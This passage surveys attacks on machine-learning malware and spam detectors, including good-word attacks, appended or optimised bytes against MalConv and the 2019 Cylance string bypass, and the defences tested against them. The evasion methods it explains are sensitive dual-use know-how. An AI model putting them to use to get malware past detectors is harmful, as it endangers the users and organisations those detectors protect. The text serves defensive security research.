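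Unlike files extracted from an archive, a document's parsed contents stay in the memory of the program that opens it. In one of Jana and Shmatikov's experiments, ClamAV caught an infected file after it was extracted from a malformed archive, but missed an infected Word document even as OpenOffice was opening it. Software that monitors a program's memory or behaviour can avoid this gap because it observes the result of parsing instead of having to predict it, though its alert may come late.

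Jana and Shmatikov conclude that differences in file processing are a fundamental flaw of network and cloud scanners, whatever detection method they use. Even a sandbox has to identify and open a file correctly before it can observe anything. They consider scanners on the user's computer better placed to avoid this flaw, although many have the same parsing faults as the network versions. Checking files on each computer also loses much of the benefit of a gateway, which protects many machines and is easier to maintain.

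## Appended benign content against learned malware classifiers

A classifier that learns from examples can read every byte of a malicious file, parse it correctly and still let it through if harmless content outweighs the malicious part. Spammers were among the first to exploit this.

### Good words in spam

In a *good word attack*, a spammer adds words that are typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well this worked against two popular kinds of filter. They trained each filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, then tested it on 10,000 later messages.

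The simpler filter, naive Bayes, gives a message with the words $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the score

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}.$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word adds a fixed amount, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. A word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam contributes $\log(1/10)$, or about −2.3. The filter is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each type of mail. The word "meeting" therefore lowers the score by the same amount in an agenda and in an advertisement for pills. The other filter, maximum entropy, learns its weights differently but also adds them.

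Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Any set of words whose weights total −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. The number of words this takes depends on what the spammer knows:

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the score worse | Makes the score worse |
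| Common English words | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary writing but not in spam | 112 | 149 |
| After a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| After more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The second and third rows use whichever collection of English text worked best against each filter. Random words backfired because most email was already spam and many spammers had tried random words, so the filters had learned to associate such words with spam.

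On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But a spammer who could send test messages could fool it more easily, because it relied heavily on a few words. One feature had a weight of −0.63, nearly two-thirds of what the median spam message needed to get past the filter. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights, which raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100% but still left it more vulnerable than naive Bayes. They expected even smaller weights to make the filter less accurate when nobody was attacking it.

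Both filters wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, partly because users had mislabelled some messages. The filters were more vulnerable at a 5% false positive rate, probably because flagging less mail requires a higher threshold, so a typical spam message's score doesn't have to drop as much to get through.

Lowd and Meek considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can work the same words into plausible sentences. The filter could sometimes give the wrong answer on purpose to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer could send more tests, and the errors would harm ordinary users.

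Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. In one experiment, 63% of the spam that naive Bayes had blocked got through once good words were added, as did almost all the spam that maximum entropy had blocked. After they added examples of the attack to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. They didn't test what happens when a spammer then searches for new words. They assume "(and hope!)" that a filter's operator can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words.

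Adding benign content also works outside email. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a paper on Android malware detection, collects several cases in which the evidence of harm was still available to the classifier. One team evaded the classifier Chrome then used to detect phishing pages by adding features typical of harmless pages. Šrndić and Laskov added content to malicious PDF files, which lowered the PDFRATE detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Other researchers transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones.

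### How MalConv scores a file

These classifiers work from a list of features, such as words or the permissions an app requests, which other software has to extract first. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, built MalConv to score a Windows program directly from its bytes. They wanted to avoid parsing because malware often breaks format rules, and the code that handles this needs constant maintenance. Without a parser, however, the model has no built-in way to tell which bytes Windows will use.

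*Bytes to Threats* (2026) credits MalConv with pioneering malware detection from raw bytes. Research in this area has since moved on to transformers, the type of network behind language models. MalConv is much simpler, so it is easier to see how added content changes its classification.

The network reads at most about 2 MB of a file. It pads shorter files with a special symbol that isn't a byte and drops everything past the limit in longer ones. It then replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, because byte values, which run from 0 to 255, aren't quantities. The same value can be part of an instruction, a letter or a pixel, so byte 100 isn't meaningfully halfway to byte 200.

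MalConv next divides the file into windows of 500 bytes that don't overlap, which gives at most 4,195 windows. It has 128 *filters*, each of which has learned to respond to certain patterns of bytes, and every filter gives every window a number. Let $f_k(w_i)$ be the response of filter $k$ to window $w_i$. For each filter, MalConv keeps only the highest response anywhere in the file:

$$m_k=\max_i f_k(w_i),\qquad k=1,\dots,128.$$

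This step is called *max pooling*. The network's last layers combine the 128 numbers into one score between 0 and 1, and a file that scores 0.5 or more counts as malware. Each filter contributes one number from one window, so at most 128 windows can affect the result.

Raff and colleagues chose the maximum over the average because an informative feature may occur only once in a program, and averaging would dilute it. The maximum also gave better accuracy in their tests.

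They had first tried training the network on separate pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes, which would have needed much less memory. The network reached accuracies of up to 95%, but often only 65% to 80% on new files. Most of a malicious program is standard code that any program might contain, so when the researchers labelled every piece of it malicious, the network memorised the training files instead of learning what malware has in common.

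Trained on about two million files, MalConv reached 94.0% accuracy on one test set and 90.9% on another, with malicious and harmless files weighted equally. Raff and colleagues also expected it to be harder to evade than older models that look for exact byte sequences, because changing one byte is enough to remove a feature those models rely on.

Max pooling changes what an attacker has to add. Suppose someone appends new windows $a_1, a_2, \dots$ to a file. The number for filter $k$ becomes

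$$m_k'=\max\Bigl(m_k,\ \max_j f_k(a_j)\Bigr)\ \ge\ m_k.$$

Appended content can't lower any of the 128 numbers, so it can't erase a sign of malware. The exception is the window in which the original file ends, because some of the new bytes fall inside it. Appended content can raise numbers that the last layers count as signs of harmless software, but only if a new window draws a stronger response from a filter than anything already in the file. Non-negative networks are designed to prevent this kind of evasion.

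If the model instead averaged a score between 0 and 1 from each window, an attacker would need a lot of padding. A file of 990,000 bytes has 1,980 windows, and 10,000 more bytes add 20, which could move the average by at most 0.01. With max pooling, one window can change all 128 numbers if it contains the right bytes, so the attacker needs less padding but has to know more about the model.

### Why the program still runs

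Windows ignores appended bytes because it loads only the sections listed in the section table in a program's headers. Inserting bytes in the middle of a file is riskier because it shifts everything after them, which makes the positions in the table wrong unless the attacker corrects them. An attacker who only appends bytes doesn't need to understand how the program works.

Appended bytes are also easy to find. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) notes that a defender can detect them by inspecting the file's header or section table. MalConv does not make this check, so it scores the appended bytes with the rest of the file, just as a classifier might include the hidden pixels of a cropped picture.

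### Random, copied and optimised bytes

Kolosnjaji and colleagues ran the first attack of this kind on MalConv. They trained their own copy of the network on half of 13,195 programs and kept the other half for testing. They then took 200 malicious test files and appended up to 10,000 bytes to each, less than 1% of the network's input. They tried random bytes and *optimised* bytes, which they chose using full access to the model to lower the malware score. The optimised bytes got 60% of the files past the network, while random ones were "not really effective".

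Kolosnjaji and colleagues averaged their results over three splits of the data into training and test files. Before any attack, recall averaged 84.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 percentage points. The network had not learned to recognize malware reliably, since its recall varied this much with the choice of training files. The researchers acknowledge that their small dataset may have made evasion easier, as may their decision to let the network read up to 1 MB of each file instead of 2 MB.

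Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*. Two of them worked at the security company FireEye, which gave the team access to 12.5 million programs for training. They compared three MalConv models: one trained on all of these programs, one trained on about 8,600, which is about as many as in the earlier study, and a publicly available one trained on 900,000. For each model, they took 400 malicious files it detected and appended three kinds of content. The table shows how many of the files evaded detection after the team added 10,000 bytes.

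| Training files | Random bytes | Bytes copied from harmless programs | Optimised bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,600 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

Appending random bytes never evaded detection, at any length or on any of the three models. Zero successes in 400 files is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.75%, which is too low for an attacker to rely on. The result also suggests that MalConv doesn't use file size in its verdicts, since otherwise random padding would have changed some of them.

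Suciu and colleagues also tried the earlier team's method of optimising bytes, but none of the altered files evaded detection. One known difference is that their network filled unused space with the special symbol, as the original MalConv did, while the earlier team used zero bytes. The two teams also trained on different files. Nobody has shown which difference explains the conflicting results, so the 60% is best read as a result for one group of small models. The 71% is better evidence that optimised padding can defeat MalConv, because it comes from a different method and a model trained on far more data.

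On the small model, copied harmless content was the main danger and optimised bytes hardly mattered. The reverse was true on the largest model, so testing only the small one would have been misleading about both.

Suciu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training files that don't hold for others. The small model was only 73% accurate on the full test set, compared with 89% for the largest. A network trained on only 4,000 harmless programs may treat particular passages from them as proof that a file is harmless. Copying such a passage into malware then works, but only because the network was trained on too little harmless software to learn that the passage means little.

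Suciu and colleagues suggest that a better model is easier to defeat with optimised bytes because more training data teaches it more about how bytes follow one another. Their method uses what the network has learned to decide which bytes to add, so it chooses more effective bytes when the network is well trained. They expected a more thorough search to succeed more often, so the 1% success rate against the small model isn't evidence that it was robust, but mainly a sign that its poor training hampered this particular attack.

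Researchers commonly collect harmless training files from a clean installation of Windows with a few popular applications. Raff and colleagues, who designed MalConv, found that a model trained on such files learns to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign", so it does well on more files from the same source and badly on programs from real computers. They therefore used training files from an antivirus company. Such data isn't public and few other researchers could have obtained it, so outsiders have often had to test attacks on models that no company would deploy.

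The 71% figure has several limits. The attackers had full access to the model, and the test covered only files below 990,000 bytes. In a separate sample of 200 malicious files, 13% already exceeded the network's 2 MB limit. Truncation would have blocked the attack on those files because the network would not have read anything appended to them, but it would also have kept the network from reading the end of the original program. The altered files also rarely worked across models. When the team took files that had evaded one of the two larger models and tried them on the other, at most 2 of 400 got through.

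The researchers chose the 10,000-byte limit themselves. The attack's success rate against the largest model rose from 13% with 500 bytes, the size of a single window, to 30% with 2,000, 52% with 5,000 and 71% with 10,000, and was still rising at that point. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) criticises research on attacks for assuming small changes, which are convenient to analyse but unrealistic. Anyone who can write to a file can usually change as much of it as they like, and Emotet's operators, for example, added about 500 MB to theirs.

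The 2018 results for random and copied bytes have held up with ten times as much padding. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 malicious files that MalConv detects. Appending up to 100 KB of random bytes allowed none of the files to evade detection, and appending harmless bytes allowed 0% to 1% to do so.

Part of the explanation is that MalConv relies heavily on file headers. Raff and colleagues found that about 60% of the windows of bytes that mattered to the network came from a program's main header. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) calculated how much each byte contributed to the score of a publicly available MalConv model. The headers again outweighed the other parts of the file, including the code. Even an obsolete header that modern Windows almost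 entirely ignores affected the score. Demetrio and colleagues conclude that MalConv learned incidental differences in how harmless and malicious files are put together more than it learned what malware does.

Content at the end of a file therefore competes with strong signals at the beginning. In the sample of 200 malicious files, MalConv selected 79% of its windows from the first 0.5 MB, although 45% of the files were longer than that. Suciu and colleagues also tested changes to unused gaps between a program's sections. Changing about 1,000 bytes in these gaps let 27% of files evade the largest model, compared with about 20% when the same number of bytes was appended. They think the surrounding original content makes the changed bytes more effective.

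*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes defence against appended and altered bytes as a well-studied problem that training with examples of the attack has helped address. Newer attacks are harder to detect. They insert instructions that do nothing and detours that lead back to the original code, changing the paths through the program but not what it does.

### Cylance in July 2019

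The weakness in MalConv, a research model, also turned up in Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. Its maker, then part of BlackBerry, promoted it as an alternative to older methods. On 18 July 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*. It reported that appending the same list of text strings to almost any malicious program made the product classify the program as harmless, even though the malicious code was unchanged.

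The researchers had looked for this weakness on purpose. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told SearchSecurity (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*) that the analysis, bypass and blog post took about a week in total. He said the target was the idea of relying on AI alone, and that Cylance was well known and easy to download.

Published success rates differ. Skylight reported that the strings worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and, in its best run, on 88.54% of a larger set of 384 files. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives a rate of over 83% for the same set, probably from an earlier run. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. Cylance didn't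 explain the gap, and its sample may have been different. The centre considered the difference unimportant because at either rate an attacker could easily find a version that worked. Even unskilled attackers could do this, since they wouldn't have to rewrite any malware.

By 21 July, three days after publication, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) had confirmed the problem and corrected the scoring on its own servers. An update for customers' computers was to follow within days. The company disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as universal and said the bypass affected one of several anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The company's statement, reposted by the reseller Integrity360 as *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, advises customers to turn on two of the product's other protections, memory monitoring and script control.

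Skylight did not warn the company in advance. Ashkenazy said the team didn't regard the bypass as a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, accepted the finding but called the way Skylight released it "completely irresponsible".

Cylance's fix had three parts. The company added parser checks to detect tampering before the model scores a file and keep the tampering from affecting the score. It changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, which limits how far one kind of evidence can outweigh the rest. It also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, which gives attackers less to work with but may make the model less accurate on ordinary files. Cylance published no detection or false-alarm figures for the corrected model.

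Ashkenazy doubted that a quick fix would solve the underlying problem, because a list of forbidden strings would be easy to get around. A real solution would mean choosing new features, retraining the model and relying much less on strings. On 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they couldn't verify this.

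In its note of 1 August, the CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the specific strings Skylight had used and to make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and recommended other precautions as well. It saw the product's reliance on a few details as one case of a general weakness in machine learning, so it didn't expect an easy solution.

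The centre based that judgement on an analogy with face recognition and the vision systems of self-driving cars, where attackers had deceived neural networks of a similar structure. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would make such deception harder, although both 2018 studies of MalConv had already tested this. They support the centre's view that additions to a working program can fool a neural network, but they also show that most additions fail.

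Both of the note's writers later worked on the paper by Spring and colleagues, which reports that the only known fix for this kind of flaw amounts to defence in depth, or several layers of protection. The note likewise recommends that companies also check downloaded files at their mail server or web proxy, and that antivirus developers keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Skylight, despite its differences with Cylance, wanted a similar combination, in which AI handles unknown files and older techniques check its conclusions. Vendors would then have to maintain several systems, and would lose some of the low running costs that made AI products attractive.

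### Why harmless content fooled one model and not the other

Appending ordinary text strings to malware made Cylance's model classify it as harmless, but adding copied harmless content almost never got malware past a well-trained MalConv. Harmless content affected the two models' classifications in different ways.

According to the CERT Coordination Center, Cylance's design included some unusual choices that let it exempt certain software, and it relied too much on a particular set of strings. Loeb suggests that the company made an exception because the product had raised too many false alarms. The strings worked like very strong good words. The model treated their presence as evidence that a file was benign, without checking whether the file was the software they normally belong to. A list of approved hashes would exempt only files that matched exactly.

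MalConv uses max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response from each of its 128 filters, rather than matching a list of strings. A copied passage therefore affects the score only if some filter responds to it more strongly than to anything in the original file. Malware already contains plenty of ordinary material, such as standard headers and common library code, so the filters that respond to such material have probably responded strongly already. Adding another ordinary passage would then leave most of the 128 values unchanged. Optimised bytes are different because the attacker builds them to produce responses that ordinary programs don't. This explanation follows from how max pooling works, but neither of the 2018 studies tested it directly.

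The attackers' knowledge also differed. Skylight studied the product and then chose strings that it favoured, while Suciu and colleagues copied the opening bytes of harmless programs without searching for the most effective ones. Selection can matter a great deal. In Lowd and Meek's work on spam, random dictionary words made things worse for the spammer, but nine well-chosen words were enough. The 1% for MalConv therefore applies to an attacker who copies harmless content without selecting it. Someone who searched a large collection of harmless programs for the passages that MalConv responds to most might do better.

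## Defences tested on malware classifiers

MalConv, a neural network that scores a program's raw bytes, has two weaknesses that attackers can exploit with padding. It ignores everything after the first 2 MB of a file, and content added within that limit can outweigh the signs of malware. Researchers removed the limit in 2020 with little downside. The second weakness has been harder to fix, and most defences either make the classifier less accurate or stop working once the attacker adds enough content.

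### Reading the whole file

MalConv read only the first 2 MB of each file because of memory constraints. Training software normally stores every filter's response at every position in a file so that it can adjust the network's weights later. Even with the 2 MB limit, the original MalConv needed 128 GB of graphics memory. An attacker could evade it by placing malicious code after the first 2 MB. The limit also affected ordinary files. In Ember2018, a public collection of 800,000 Windows programs, 14.2% were larger than 2 MB and the largest was 271 MB.

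Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, realised that nearly all the stored numbers were unnecessary, because max pooling lets at most 128 windows affect the score or the training. Their version, MalConv2, processes a file in two steps:

1. It goes through the file in overlapping chunks. For each filter, it records the highest response so far and where that response occurred, and discards the rest.
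2. It copies the winning windows into one short sequence and runs the network on that sequence, this time storing what training needs.

With 512-byte windows, the short sequence has at most 128 × 512 = 65,536 bytes, whether the file is 1 MB or 271 MB, so memory use no longer grows with file length. The method wouldn't work for a network that averages its responses, because every position would then affect the result.

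| Version | Graphics memory | Time per pass through the training files | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first 2 MB only | 128 GB | 21 h 29 min | 91.27% |
| Whole file | 1.1 GB | 1 h 10 min | 91.14% |
| Whole file with gating | 2.2 GB | 4 h 5 min | 93.29% |

Reading whole files made almost no difference to accuracy on ordinary programs, but it stops attackers from hiding code past the point where the classifier would otherwise stop reading.

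The last row adds *gating*, which the memory savings made practical. The original network looks for patterns in each window separately, so it can't learn, for example, that encryption code is more suspicious in a program that also accesses the computer's files. Gating summarises the whole file and uses the summary to multiply the responses at each position by a number between 0 and 1. In one malicious program, ten filters with gating picked out code for connecting to the internet, which none had picked out without it. The program also contained suspicious web addresses thousands of bytes away from that code.

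Gating may also give attackers a new way to evade detection. Appended content becomes part of the summary and could reduce the responses to the malicious part, which it can't do in the original design. The evidence is mixed. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) attacked both designs with 500 malicious files in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*. Optimised bytes at the end of files and in unused gaps reduced the gated network's recall from 95.0% to 70.2%, and the original's only from 94.2% to 85.0%. But when they inserted sections from harmless programs, the gated network caught 93.8% of the files and the original only 26.2%.

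Some newer detectors truncate files again. In *Malformer*, Howard, Aryal and colleagues (2026) credit MalConv2 with eliminating a major weakness, but their own detector leaves out the end of large files. It converts each program into several forms, including a picture of only the first 3 MiB (about 3.1 million bytes) and a ten-second sound clip of only the first 320,000 bytes.

### Forbidding negative weights

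Fleshman and colleagues forbade negative weights, so nothing in a file can lower its malware score. This was meant to stop added content from outweighing the malicious part.

The simplest case is a linear classifier. Let $x_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present in a file and 0 if it is absent, let $w_i$ be the feature's weight, and let $b$ be a fixed number. The classifier flags the file if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + b \ge 0.$$

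An additive adversary can change a feature from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. If $x'$ describes the file after the additions, the score changes by

$$\sum_i w_i\,(x'_i - x_i)\ \ge\ 0,$$

because neither factor in any term is negative. Additions therefore raise the score or leave it unchanged. A classifier with this property is called *monotone*.

The first sum can't be negative, so $b$ must be negative, or the classifier would flag every file. A file counts as harmless by default, and the classifier flags it only if it contains enough suspicious features to overcome $b$. Features typical of harmless software end up with weights of zero. They help determine $b$ during training, but they can't help a particular file pass.

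The same reasoning applies to a neural network if anything the attacker adds can only raise its inputs and no layer turns a higher input into a lower output. To enforce the second condition, the training software resets any negative weight to zero after each adjustment.

Fleshman and colleagues tested the idea against an attacker with full knowledge of each classifier. The byte-sequence model in the table is a linear classifier that looks for about 67,000 short byte sequences.

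| Classifier | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Byte-sequence model | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam filter, 2006 mail | 100% | 0% | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | 100% | 0% | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The accuracy figures, which are for unaltered files and messages, understate how much the defence weakened MalConv's detection of ordinary malware. Its recall fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, so it missed four times as much. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because antivirus companies prefer missed malware to false alarms, and because an undefended classifier is nearly useless under attack. The first reason applies less well to the 2006 spam filter, which missed far more spam while the share of its flags that were correct also fell, from 97.4% to 91.2%.

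They also suggest running an ordinary classifier most of the time and switching to the non-negative one during an attack. The operator would need a reliable sign of an attack, and they propose using the non-negative model's confidence, which was much lower on attacked files.

The remaining 0.6% of evasions came from an oversight in MalConv's design. Malicious training files were probably shorter than harmless ones on average, so the network had learned to treat the symbol that fills unused space as weak evidence of malware. Adding anything to a file, even random bytes, replaced some of these symbols and removed that evidence. The proposed fix, which MalConv2 includes, is to represent the symbol by zeros so that it carries no information.

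### Disputes over the guarantee

In *Mal2GCN*, Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) argue that non-negative weights can't make MalConv monotone. Deriving monotonicity from non-negative weights assumes that adding something to a file raises the classifier's input, but in MalConv's embedding layer, the numbers that represent a new byte can be higher or lower than those they replace. Kargarnovin and colleagues also cite three studies in which appending content evaded non-negative MalConv.

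In their own test, the researchers added harmless-looking code that never runs to a malicious program's source code, then compiled 2,000 versions. Ordinary MalConv missed 92.85% of them and non-negative MalConv missed 99.92%. Since every version came from the same program, these rates may not apply to other malware. Compiling the altered source also changes bytes throughout the file, and the researchers suspect that this removed many of the patterns MalConv relied on. If so, the attack removed evidence as well as adding content, and the guarantee doesn't cover removal.

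The objection about the embedding layer is weaker when an attacker only appends content. Max pooling prevents new windows from lowering any filter's highest response, whatever numbers represent the new bytes. If the layers after max pooling have non-negative weights, the score can't fall either. This narrower guarantee requires the original windows to stay the same and the filler symbol to carry no evidence. It doesn't cover content inserted in the middle of a file, which shifts later bytes into different windows.

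A faulty model may explain some of the reported failures. Gibert and colleagues found that the non-negative MalConv supplied for a public contest, the Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition, used an unsuitable output called softmax. It calculates one value for malware, $v_m$, and another for harmless software, $v_b$, and combines them:

$$P(\text{malware})=\frac{e^{v_m}}{e^{v_m}+e^{v_b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_m-v_b)}}.$$

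Anything that raises $v_b$ lowers the probability of malware, even if every weight in the network is non-negative. The subtraction brings back the negative evidence that the defence was supposed to exclude. Fleshman and colleagues had warned about this in their paper and used a single malware output instead. William Fleshman won the competition in 2019 by adding text to files, with a 100% evasion rate, according to the security company CrowdStrike's post *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019).

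Gibert and colleagues also failed to reproduce the original paper's results. They found no public code or trained model and left the defence out of their comparison. Kargarnovin and colleagues did train a non-negative MalConv, and its accuracy fell from 94.98% to 90.50%, a drop similar to the one in the original paper. The loss of accuracy therefore has independent support. The 0.6% evasion rate comes from one team's experiment, though the mathematics makes a low rate plausible.

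### Monotone detectors with a lower cost

Kargarnovin and colleagues applied non-negative weights to a different description of a program, a map of which functions call which others. Each function's entry lists the system functions it calls and the text it uses. Their detector caught all 2,000 altered versions of the test program. Requiring non-negative weights lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 97.44% to 96.41%.

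The proof covers harmless content added inside a program's existing functions, but it doesn't cover adding new functions. The detector averages its results over all functions, so an attacker could pull the average down by adding many new ones with low values.

*More Is Never Less* describes MalSets, an Android detector that uses max pooling. Software first extracts text strings from an app, such as the permissions it requests. A network converts each string into a list of numbers, and max pooling keeps the highest value at each position across the lists. A final layer turns those values into a score. Only this final layer needs non-negative weights, because the earlier layers process each string separately and max pooling prevents a new string from lowering any value.

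This arrangement leaves the network freer to learn than one with non-negative weights throughout. An earlier monotone detector had lost about 13% of its detection rate, which its designers accepted in exchange for security. Such detectors also worked from a fixed list of strings chosen during training. This was a serious limitation, since 85% of the distinct strings in the test period of the dataset used for MalSets had never appeared in the training year. MalSets uses a general text model that can represent any string, including new ones.

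None of five attacks evaded MalSets, even when each could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The proof covers any number of additions, so these tests mainly confirm that the software works as designed. MalSets also matched the best conventional detectors on unaltered apps over 30 months with monthly retraining, which was a less predictable result.

The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise features. A monotone detector also can't use evidence that an app is legitimate. If some malware differed from ordinary apps only by lacking certain features, the detector couldn't flag it without flagging ordinary apps too.

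### Voting by chunks

Gibert and colleagues limit how much each part of a file can influence the verdict. They divide the file into equal-sized chunks, and a neural network classifies each one separately as malicious or harmless. The file gets the majority label, and a tie counts as malicious.

The network trains on one randomly chosen chunk of a file at a time. This makes it less accurate on single chunks, but voting across chunks recovers most of the lost accuracy. With 512-byte chunks, MalConv's accuracy was 96.06%, compared with 96.96% for the ordinary version.

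Content inserted in the middle of a file would normally shift everything after it into different chunks and could change many votes. To prevent this, the system first adds zeros to the file's headers and sections so that each fills a whole number of chunks. Inserted content then occupies separate chunks, and the votes for the original chunks stay the same.

The system can therefore give a *certificate*, a proof that no insertion up to a certain size will change the verdict on a particular file. Let $n_m$ be the number of chunks voted malicious, $n_b$ the number voted harmless, and $\Delta$ the number of inserted chunks. In the worst case, every inserted chunk votes harmless. The file still counts as malware if

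$$n_m \ge n_b+\Delta.$$

Suppose a file has 14 malicious votes and 6 harmless ones. If an attacker inserts 8 chunks that are all classified as harmless, the vote is tied 14 to 14, which counts as malicious. A ninth harmless chunk would make it 14 to 15, and the file could pass.

Overwriting an existing chunk can cut the malicious votes' lead by two instead of one, because it can remove a malicious vote and add a harmless one. The condition for overwritten chunks is therefore $n_m \ge n_b+2\Delta$, and the same file could withstand only four.

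Gibert and colleagues also ran attacks that searched for effective content by repeatedly querying each detector. The table shows the percentage of the 500 malicious files that each of three versions of MalConv caught. The random deletion version classifies many copies of a file, each with different bytes missing.

| Attack | No defence | Random deletion | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
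| Content at the end and in unused gaps | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% |
| Content between the headers and the first section | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% |
| Sections from harmless programs | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| Content in enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| Combination of these methods | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% |

Chunk voting did best against every attack. All the files were 1 MB or smaller before the attacks, and the harmless sections could at most roughly double a file's content.

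### Why the certificate runs out

The certificate depends on the margin $n_m-n_b$, which the original votes fix, but the attacker can keep adding chunks. Even if all $N$ chunks of a file vote malicious, $N+1$ inserted chunks could outvote them. Therefore, no file can have a certificate against an insertion larger than itself, however accurate the network is.

The measurements match this reasoning. With 512-byte chunks, Gibert and colleagues correctly classified 94.9% of files and certified the results when the inserted content was 10% of the file's size. That share fell to 85.6% when the inserted content was 50% of the file's size, 43.1% at 90% and zero at 100%. Emotet's operators went far beyond this range, inflating one file to about 890 times its original size.

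Even without a certificate, an attack succeeds only if the inserted chunks look harmless to the network, which they often do in practice. When Gibert and colleagues added at least as much harmless code as a file already contained, detection fell significantly. They acknowledge this as a key weakness but argue that the defence still forces attackers to add far more than the few hundred bytes that can defeat an undefended network. That is a small obstacle if the attacker can easily add hundreds of megabytes of padding, but a larger one if a mail server or upload limit restricts file size.

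An any-window rule, which flags a file if any chunk is classified as malicious, has no majority vote for an attacker to overturn, but one misclassified chunk would be enough to flag a harmless file.

### Random deletion and a broader test

RS-Del, the random deletion method in the table, dates from 2023. It classifies copies of a file with random bytes deleted and takes a majority vote. A small insertion is completely deleted from some of the copies, which makes a statistical guarantee possible, but part of a long insertion almost always remains. According to Gibert and colleagues, RS-Del reached 91% certified accuracy against changes of up to 128 bytes, while practical attacks usually change thousands.

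EXE-Bench, the 2026 comparison of 30 detectors co-led by Gibert, tested both chunk voting and random deletion and found much less benefit. Ponte and colleagues scored each detector's robustness from 0 to 1, based on how much altered malware it still caught as the changes grew from a few bytes to megabytes. MalConv scored 0.18 without a defence, 0.11 with fixed-size chunk voting and 0.14 with random deletion. Chunk voting also lowered the score of BBDnn, the most robust neural network in the comparison, from 0.79 to 0.58, but raised the scores of two weaker networks from 0.06 to 0.15 and from 0.01 to 0.19.

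The test should have favoured the defended networks, because they faced only altered files that the researchers had made to fool other detectors. Attacking the defended networks directly would have taken too much computing time. They probably scored low partly because many of the additions were large compared with the original files, and the chunk-voting certificate does not cover additions that large.

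The speed scores imply that random deletion also slowed MalConv, from about 0.02 seconds per file to about 1.7 seconds. Chunk voting with fixed-size chunks was as fast as the ordinary network.

A conventional classifier with no certified defence had the highest robustness score, 0.80. It uses expert-designed features, including details of a program's headers, sections and imported functions. BBDnn scored nearly as high, but it reads only the first 100 KB of a file. This may have protected it from content added later, and none of the benchmark's attacks was designed to push malicious code beyond the first 100 KB.

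### Training on altered files

In *adversarial training*, developers add examples of an attack to the training data, much as Lowd and Meek did when they retrained their spam filters. This doesn't require a new type of classifier and doesn't necessarily make the existing one less accurate. When Kargarnovin and colleagues added 2,000 altered files to MalConv's training data, its accuracy on ordinary files rose from 94.98% to 95.72%.

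Its recall on altered files rose from 7.15% to only 35.65%, even though the same method had produced the training examples and the test files. The call-graph detector improved from 40.05% to 75.20%, still well below the 100% it reached with non-negative weights. Kargarnovin and colleagues think adversarial training works poorly here because attackers can vary the size, content and position of their additions almost without limit. The training examples cover only a few of the possibilities. Gibert and colleagues add that the method takes a lot of computing power and requires developers to know what changes to expect.

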